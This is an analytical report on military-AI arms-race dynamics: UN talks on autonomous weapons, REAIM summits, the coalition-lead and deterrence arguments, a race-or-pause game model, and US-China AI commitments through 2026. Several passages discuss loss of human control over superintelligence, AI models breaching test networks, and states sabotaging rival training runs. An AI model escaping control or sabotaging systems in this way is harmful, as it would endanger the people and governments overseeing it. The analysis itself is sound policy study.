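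These rules are meant to protect civilians and would do little about the military balance. Suppose one bloc builds a swarm of drones that can destroy the other's mobile missile launchers in a desert. A commander approves the area, no civilians are nearby, and the drones shut down after an hour. The swarm would probably satisfy both parts of the proposal, yet it is the type of weapon that makes a rival fear a first strike. Even complete success in Geneva would therefore leave much of link two, the matching response, unaffected. It could do more to weaken link three, because limits on time and area make it less likely that a weapon starts a fight nobody ordered.

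### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ran until 2026, and the convention's members met in Geneva that November to decide what should follow. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged them to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that seven states had proposed opening negotiations. The table compares their position with those described in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws partly on diplomats' accounts to Politico.

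| Governments | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | Start negotiating rules |
| Germany | An "international instrument", not a binding protocol |
| France | A text with binding and non-binding parts |
| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | Against binding rules |
| United States | Five more years of talks, on optional guidelines |
| Russia | No formal negotiations |

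Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates met informally to get around its veto. They reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. An expert group will "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons and report back in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The states that wanted more gave way in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico they feared leaving with nothing.

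Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who founded the campaign group Future of Life Institute, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talk. The new mandate is some progress because it covers the instrument itself, while the old one covered only the elements of a possible instrument. But Tegmark's complaint is more relevant to the risk of a military spiral, because nothing in the decision limits what any government may build before 2028.

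### The objections, and some answers

American delegates have argued in Geneva for years that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could spare civilians because they may be more accurate than people. Russia also says existing law is enough and a new treaty would be premature.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the ban on blinding lasers was still worthwhile even though general law already applied. Existing law requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify how long a machine may search for targets without supervision. They add that a weapon accurate enough to spare civilians should have little trouble meeting the proposed rules.

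The objectors' better argument is about verification. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for human approval and later remove that requirement with a software update.

A government can also favour a ban without giving anything up. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its working paper defined these weapons by five features, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would leave China free to build nearly everything it might plan to.

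The dispute in Geneva cuts across the blocs. Russia, the United States and several American allies resisted binding rules, while most of the states pressing for them do not expect to lead in these weapons. South Korea, which faces a large hostile army across its northern border, has co-hosted summits on responsible military AI but still resists a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. This counts against link four, because the rival powers were using the forum to protect their freedom to build these weapons, not to bargain with each other over restraint.

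Consensus among so many states would be hard to reach even without these interests. If each of the 128 states had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, and each decided independently, the chance that all would accept it would be only 28 percent. In practice, governments watch one another, and a lone objector often gives in, as China did in the UN cyber talks of 2013. Russia had less to fear from objecting in 2026 because other states also opposed a treaty, and some may have been content to let Russia block it.

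### Why fewer states signed in Spain

The REAIM summits avoid the veto by letting each government choose whether to sign. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first, in The Hague in February 2023, and did not invite Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. The series was therefore never fully inclusive, though it brought the United States and China together.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
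|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 listed later | No | No |

The count on the day was more than 40 percent below the figure for Seoul. Governments often need weeks to approve a text, and the later total of 45 was about a quarter below Seoul's. This remaining fall probably had two main causes.

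First, the texts became more specific. The Hague text said little more than that military AI mattered and that armed forces should use it responsibly. The Seoul text added that people should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text set out 20 principles, including clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. None of it was binding. Even so, Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

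The other cause is that the United States, which supported the first two texts under President Biden, refused the third under President Trump. Delegates in A Coruña said some governments were reluctant to sign anything because of tension between Washington and its European allies and doubt about where it would lead.

China's record supports the first explanation, because China dropped out in 2024, before American policy changed. The American refusal fits the second explanation better, because the United States had also begun voting against UN resolutions on military AI a few months before the summit. Both powers have endorsed only one of the three REAIM texts, and it is the vaguest.

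The later texts could still be useful. An army benefits from testing its weapons and knowing who is in command even when its rivals do neither, so 45 governments can follow those principles without the United States and China. This may prevent some accidents, but it gives neither Washington nor Beijing a reason to expect restraint from the other.

### What the General Assembly gained by voting

Since 2023 the General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every autumn. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) favours the Assembly because any UN member can take part, unlike in Geneva. Draft resolutions go first to the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament matters, and then to the full Assembly. The table gives the committee's votes for and against, followed by abstentions.

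| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | 161–3–13 | 156–5–8 |
| Military AI in general | no draft | 165–2–6 | 166–5–5 |
| AI in nuclear command | no draft | no draft | 115–8–44 |

Support for the resolution on autonomous weapons rose again in autumn 2026, to 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

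The first resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. According to Computer Weekly, Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against it in committee, and China was among those that abstained. India objected that a second set of talks would duplicate those in Geneva. That concern is fair, because a state that dislikes the direction of one forum can ask to wait for the other, but the states that wanted faster progress had already waited ten years for the Geneva talks.

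Voting did produce results that the Geneva talks could not. The secretary-general's report, published in August 2024, drew on submissions from more than 73 countries. That autumn's resolution set up talks in New York, the first on this subject open to every state, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. Iran and North Korea, which have no vote in the Geneva talks, could take part as equals.

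The Assembly has also adopted much of the spiral theory. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* quotes the 2025 resolution as expressing concern about "the risk of an emerging arms race", miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that the 2024 resolution on military AI lists nearly the same dangers. So most governments accept links one to three, at least officially. None of these resolutions limits a weapon, and the Assembly cannot impose limits because its disarmament resolutions are only recommendations.

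### How the American vote changed

In 2024 only Russia and North Korea voted against the resolution on military AI. A year later the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full UN General Assembly then adopted the text by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

The American delegation said the resolution could lead to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare links this position to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI, and to technology companies that see even mild international controls as a threat.

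The resolution only urged states to address the risks and opportunities of military AI and asked for a three-day meeting and a summary of what people said there. The Americans objected mainly to where the talks might lead, and had some reason to, since many supporters hope for binding rules. But a government concerned only about a future treaty could attend the meeting and refuse the treaty later. If it stays away, it loses a chance to learn what worries other governments about its weapons.

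No NATO ally voted with the United States, but isolation does less political damage to a government that has told its voters it does not want international controls.

The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare reports that participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants largely agreed that they should keep consulting, and South Korea's ambassador suggested using the following months to prepare ideas for the Assembly. Exchanging information was the most promising option for reducing fear between blocs, but without the United States it could not have covered the largest known programme.

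### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2025, Mexico proposed a separate resolution on AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. It called on nuclear-armed states to make sure that humans have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United Nations recorded the vote in the full Assembly as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions and the Central African Republic as the ninth opponent.

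Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the principle that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, although several of them already accept it. Britain, France and the United States had jointly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of these decisions.

The breadth of the text may be part of the explanation. The resolution treats AI throughout the command system as a possible danger, but a military could use AI to sort satellite images or reroute messages without letting it decide anything. Japan, which depends on American nuclear weapons for its defence, abstained and said it had weighed the opportunities of AI against the risks, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*. Nuclear powers also dislike letting states without nuclear weapons tell them how to run their forces, and a promise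 they word themselves doesn't set that precedent.

If that reading is right, the open forum made agreement harder here. A shorter text about the launch decision alone might have won over some opponents, though probably not all. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons met in New York and made a similar appeal for human control. Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that none of the nuclear powers attended.

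### A forum that all five powers pay for

UNIDIR has tried a less demanding approach. In the summer of 2026 it set up a centre on AI, peace and security. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had contributed money. In October it announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre is also drafting voluntary guidelines for the companies that build these systems and studying how armed groups might misuse AI.

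Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, which may partly explain why nobody objected to it. It cannot adopt rules, so no government needs to fear losing a vote there. But it includes companies and researchers, whereas the UN's cyber talks shut out many outside organisations. An engineer may know better than a diplomat how a military AI targeting system fails. If American and Chinese engineers could agree there on how to test one properly, their governments might find it easier to adopt the same standard later. There is no sign yet that this has happened.

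### Who gets to be inclusive

The major powers used to agree more easily about civilian AI. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, with the backing of more than 120 other states (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). A few months later the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries use AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" (Oneindia, *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*). In 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*).

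The agreement had broken down by November 2026. Days after the Geneva conference, Russia put a draft on civilian AI to the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN count cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI, and it also dealt with the new panel and dialogue.

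Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future that was not dictated by a few countries and corporations. Cuba argued that developing countries should have a real say in the rules. The United States replied that the draft favoured some technologies over others. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft broke with an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before its substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural.

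Many of the governments on each side had taken the opposite position on weapons. Russia wanted the UN to bring everyone together on civilian AI, but it had just kept the European Union's observers out of the talks in Geneva. European governments had voted for open talks on military AI, but they rejected a text that called for the UN to play a similar role on civilian AI. Each side tended to favour wide participation where it expected to like the result. The United States was more consistent, since it opposed both Russia's draft and the resolution on military AI.

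Zambia abstained for the more practical reason that no money was guaranteed to help developing countries take part meaningfully in the second global dialogue. Even when a forum is open to 193 states, those that can afford to send experts may do most of the talking.

### What each voting rule does to a text

A text adopted by consensus can be no stronger than the least willing state will accept. Majority voting or voluntary signature allows a much stronger text, but the unwilling states stay outside it.

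A made-up example shows the trade-off between a text's strength and its coverage. Each text gets a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it restrains autonomous weapons. The leading military powers own 80 percent of these weapons and would accept a 2 at most, while the other states own 20 percent and would accept an 8. A consensus text would therefore score 2 and cover all the weapons. A majority text would score 8 but cover only a fifth of them, so its average across all weapons would be 1.6, slightly less restraint than the consensus text provides.

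If the leading powers would accept nothing, consensus produces 0 and the majority text still produces 1.6. The Geneva conference was close to that situation on binding rules, which is a good argument for moving the talks elsewhere. But the majority text covers none of the weapons that the rival powers aim at each other, and those are the weapons that drive a spiral.

### Would a treaty without the major powers help?

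Campaigners who want to move the talks out of Geneva often point to the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the members of the same weapons convention agreed only on tighter limits for mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block the text. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, but the others refused, and it did not join the 122 states that signed the treaty that December.

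The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost stopped. The treaty also influenced some governments that never joined. By 2014 the United States had promised to follow its main rules outside the Korean peninsula. The United States withdrew that promise in 2020 and restored it in 2022, then agreed in November 2024 to send mines to Ukraine.

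Russia, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty. All five border Russia and cited the threat from it. They had kept to the ban while an attack seemed unlikely, but gave it up when their neighbour looked dangerous, as the prisoner's dilemma would predict. This matters for talks about military AI because a spiral is also most dangerous when states feel threatened.

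Mines were also easier to give up. Most armies could defend a border in other ways, and the victims were often farmers and children who stepped on a mine years after a war ended. Autonomous weapons could offer a much larger military advantage, and so far few people can point to a death that one of them clearly caused. Campaigners would find it harder to stigmatize software than mines, especially when a defender such as Ukraine is using it.

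Judging by their positions in Geneva, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand would very likely join a treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey probably would not, and France and Germany were already looking for something weaker than a treaty. Most members would therefore be countries that the United States, Russia and China are not arming against, so their restraint would do little to slow a race between those three.

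The treaty could still affect the rivals. A few NATO members might sign and then refuse to join operations that use weapons the treaty bans, which would put pressure on the United States to change them. But voters and journalists can press a democratic government in ways they cannot press China's or Russia's, so the pressure could fall mostly on one bloc. An American official could reasonably call that a one-sided concession. If the other bloc exploited the imbalance, the treaty might make the United States less willing to negotiate.

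The better argument for such a treaty is its possible effect on smaller wars. If dozens of states refused to buy or sell autonomous weapons that target people, fewer armies and armed groups would have them. That could prevent local arms races and save lives, even if it did nothing to improve relations between the great powers. But the treaty's effect would depend partly on China, because Chinese factories make many of the parts in cheap drones.

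A major power can also join a treaty years after its adoption. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that worked by consensus. The General Assembly adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained, then joined in 2020. But that treaty regulates exports and does not limit what China may build for its own forces. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have enough votes to adopt one in the General Assembly if the Geneva talks fail again in 2028. They would be asking the major powers to accept limits on their own armies' weapons, which is a much bigger request.

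## Lead by coalition or agree on limits: the argument and the US-China channel, 2023 to 2026

The main alternative to inclusive talks is to get ahead first and negotiate later. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would develop AI quickly, protect its supply chain, and keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that backed it. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would do better to take the same offer than to keep competing.

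This plan avoids the problems that stalled the Geneva talks. A coalition can start without its rivals' consent, so no single state can block it. If it succeeds, it will have benefits to offer or withhold, which a UN conference does not. Democracies' greatest fear about an unverified agreement is that they will hold back while a dictatorship secretly builds, and the plan protects them from that. A lead in AI might also give Beijing a reason to bargain, as NATO's missiles did for Moscow in the 1980s.

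Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a healthy lead could also help with safety, because the United States could give up part of it to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on control. A country level with its rival can't do that without fearing it will lose.

Amodei now puts more weight on slowing down. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wanted to deny China chips so that democracies would have time to build AI more carefully. In September he called for a slowdown. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws under which the US government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Waiting 90 days is a much smaller sacrifice when the nearest rival is a year behind than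 when it is a month behind, so a lead would make even these newer proposals easier to accept.

### Would a lead bring a bargain or a race?

Max Tegmark replied to *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, the month it appeared, with the essay *The Hopium Wars*. He called the contest a suicide race, arguing that companies are closer to building AI that outperforms people than to knowing how to control it. If so, the coalition would lose along with everyone else even if it finished first, because it could not control the AI it had built.

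Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race between the United States and China carries three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, especially over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. People might also lose control of the AI, because racing leaves less time for safety research, draws staff and money away from it, and makes both governments more secretive.

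Rendall and colleagues also question how a lead would produce an agreement. Aschenbrenner's version requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead. The United States must then either frighten China into accepting its terms or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It must also want to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

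The closest precedent for the coalition plan is the American nuclear monopoly of 1946, which did not produce an agreement. AI may be different, since chips are hard to make and the coalition would be offering more than the Baruch Plan did. But the weaker side still has to believe, as it did in 1946, that the stronger one will keep its promises after winning.

A lead in AI may also matter less than either side expects. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, James Fearon argues that even a state with an enormous economic and military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Its attack would have to destroy every nuclear weapon without ever having been rehearsed, and the defender could use decoys or other delivery methods. If Fearon is right, the coalition could not force China to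 accept much, but China would also have less reason to panic about falling behind.

Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before AI matches people across most tasks, when neither side knows how far the other has got, and that a fast and open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, answers that speed leads companies and governments to cut corners. Kreps's case also depends heavily on the race being open, and a government that is trying to win has obvious reasons to hide its progress.

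### Is China racing?

Amodei's plan makes most sense if China will race no matter what the democracies do. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear race, and they say China is not obviously talking or acting in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher they quote, concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies that would benefit from lighter regulation.

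The evidence on the other side comes mostly from business. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's announcement of a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A company's plan doesn't show what the government or the army intends. But a government that was racing might well keep quiet about it, so the lack of public signs is only moderate evidence against a race.

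A Chinese analyst could make at least as good a case against Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches people across most tasks. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Yet his administration let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States is not racing consistently either.

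China's effort to make its own chips looks more like a matching response. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators expect tighter American controls to push Chinese firms further towards self-sufficiency. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Four days before he spoke, his government had tightened the controls again, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. China wanted its own chip industry long before these controls, but they gave it more reason to hurry.

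This evidence indicates that China is competing hard in AI, but it only weakly supports the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. A coalition that acts as though such a race is already under way could therefore cause one.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a third approach in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI, and that each could sabotage the other's project to prevent it. A state might begin by spying on the project and corrupting its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centres' power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Each side would know this and hold back from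 seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading powers' position.

The idea is attractive because it needs neither trust nor a treaty. Its inventors share the fear of an unrestrained race, which they compare to "global Russian roulette". To make the threat safer, they suggest that governments agree on the order in which steps would be taken, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see more of what happens inside them.

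Critics say that deterrence by sabotaging a rival's AI projects lacks what made nuclear deterrence fairly stable. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when a training run becomes a bid for dominance, so a state could attack a harmless project or act too late to gain anything. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would stop a determined rival, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another to halt work that looks peaceful. But they don't rule out such a strike, because the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Cuba. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish.

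As a made-up example, suppose a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm and retaliation for sabotage would do it 20. If sabotage works half the time, it is worth trying when the state thinks its rival has more than a 40 percent chance of achieving dominance. If sabotage works nine times in ten, the threshold falls to about 22 percent. Better sabotage tools make the threat more convincing, but they also make an attack tempting on weaker evidence. AI models that can now take over a well-protected test network make sabotage more likely to work.

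The threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to hide and fortify its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want more openness, but a government that fears sabotage will be reluctant to show a rival where its most important computers are.

### Two states, four situations

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would choose to pause without any threat of attack. Their model has four main quantities:

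- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead. It determines each state's chance of reaching superintelligence first if both make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. When W is 1, the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm from superintelligence that escapes human control. It falls on both states, whoever built it. If C is 4, a catastrophe is four times as bad as a safe win is good.
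- Uncertainty, σ, is how little anyone knows about what it takes to succeed. When σ is high, a small lead says less about who will win.

In the model, each state either pauses or races. Pausing removes all risk, while racing makes a state faster but brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. That figure is a judgement based on surveys. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 percent of more than 2,700 AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, though typical estimates for human extinction were closer to 5 percent.

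Let s be a state's safety level, which is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, and let r be its rival's. The state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

If two evenly matched rivals both pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, each has an even chance of a safe win and so an expected payoff of 0.50. If only one races, its odds improve by a factor of e^(0.15/0.1), or about 4.5, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. With C at 4, the expected payoff from racing alone is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or 0.20. The table gives one state's payoff for several values of C.

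| | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would gain from a joint pause. This prisoner's dilemma is part of what Roussel and colleagues call preemption, which lasts until C reaches 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in a trust game, or stag hunt. Above 8.86, each state pauses even if the other races, which Roussel and colleagues call safe harmony.

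Talks matter most in the trust game, and the formula shows how much trust they would have to build. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will, but at C = 4 it needs to be only 31 percent sure. Two governments that take the danger seriously could therefore pause with much less trust than two that take it lightly.

The fourth situation, subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Both race if C is below 1.35. If C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Both pause if C is above 3.56.

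In the model, the effect of the coalition's plan depends on how much its rival fears superintelligence. When that fear is moderate (C = 3), evenly matched rivals could settle on a joint pause if they trusted each other, but if one has a large lead, the other races. When the fear is great (C = 5), evenly matched rivals still need trust to pause, but a large lead makes a joint pause the only stable outcome. The coalition would therefore need to know how much its rival fears superintelligence before pulling ahead.

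### What talks could change in the model

Reassurance does not stop the laggard in subversion, but sharing the benefits of AI could. If a promise to share lowered W from 1 to 0.7, the laggard would pause once C passed 2.19 instead of 3.56. The offer of benefits in Amodei's plan lowers W by making losing more bearable, but the coalition's military superiority raises W by making losing worse.

Evidence about the danger could raise both governments' estimates of C. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if talks on limits fail, since no state wants its rival to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that published a good way to control advanced AI would make its rival's systems safer too, and would lose little by doing so unless the method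 also made those systems more powerful.

The model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still reaches superintelligence safely and collects the prize, which makes a pause more attractive. If a lasting halt gave both states nothing, evenly matched rivals would keep to it only when C was above 5.67. The result also depends on the assumed 15 percent risk from racing. At 5 percent, a joint pause would first become stable when C reached 2.93 instead of 1.59. The model also leaves out inspectors, so it doesn't show how a state would learn that its rival had secretly started again.

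It also has only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this by noting that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, and they expect that more players would make a pause harder. Applying the same formula to three equal rivals supports that expectation. A joint pause becomes stable at C = 2.45 instead of 1.59. At C = 4, each state must be at least 63 percent sure that each of the other two will pause, assuming those two decide independently, compared with 31 percent for a single rival.

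Treating the race to superintelligence as a two-player contest is reasonable today, because American companies have the strongest models and Chinese companies are their nearest competitors. It would become less reasonable if better algorithms let other countries match them with ordinary hardware, which Rendall and colleagues expect in the long run. The two-player model also leaves out competition between companies within each country. It fits present-day military AI badly, since Russia, Israel, Ukraine and many others build such weapons. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore work for the most advanced AI but not cover most drones.

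### From Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology, and the two sides issued no joint text. They never held a second round under Biden.

The two presidents did better on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise is not legally binding, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. It also covers only the final decision, so AI could still produce the warning that leads a president to order a nuclear strike.

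Talks on AI then lapsed for nearly two years. Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under the Trump administration. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the new trade board from the Beijing summit seemed to leave out AI, advanced chips and military technology.

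Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The visit produced the most concrete commitments so far. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. It also says the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

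*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese texts side by side, and their wording on the dialogue and the channel is almost the same. One difference is that the American text says "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese text says AI. Trump prefers that term for all AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about machines that surpass people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry's list does not use it.

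Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Cold War hotline had no such definition either, and Johnson still used it well in 1967. But he knew where his own aircraft were going, whereas a government whose AI agents have broken into a foreign network may not know about it or may not want to admit it.

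### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of the interview quotes him describing the agreement in different ways. He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

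The first version might require a person to approve each target, while under the second a general could order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets, because a person launched the operation. Hardly any army plans to start a major operation without a human order, so the second version would require neither side to give up much.

China's account is different again. Xinhua's Russian-language report presents closer coordination, preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control at all times as an appeal by Xi to both countries, and doesn't mention weapons. Xinhua's English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Because China was willing to announce agreements from the meeting, it is more significant that it presented human control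 of AI only as Xi's appeal.

A vaguer report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), says the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. It adds that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence, though without going into a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation of AI the same day. Nine days later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

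| Date | Commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None beyond an exchange of views | No joint text |
| November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in both governments' accounts |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Written, in nearly identical words |
| September 2026 | Military memorandum on crisis communication | Written in China's list as a plan |
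| November 2026 | People involved in military decisions that use AI | Spoken, by an American official |

Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that after the May summit, the White House said both presidents agreed Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not confirm it. By September, China's own list included a similar line about Iran. The Shenzhen understanding could be put in writing in the same way, perhaps when Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Until then it is weak evidence of restraint, because China has published no promise for its officers to follow, and American officers have several versions of one.

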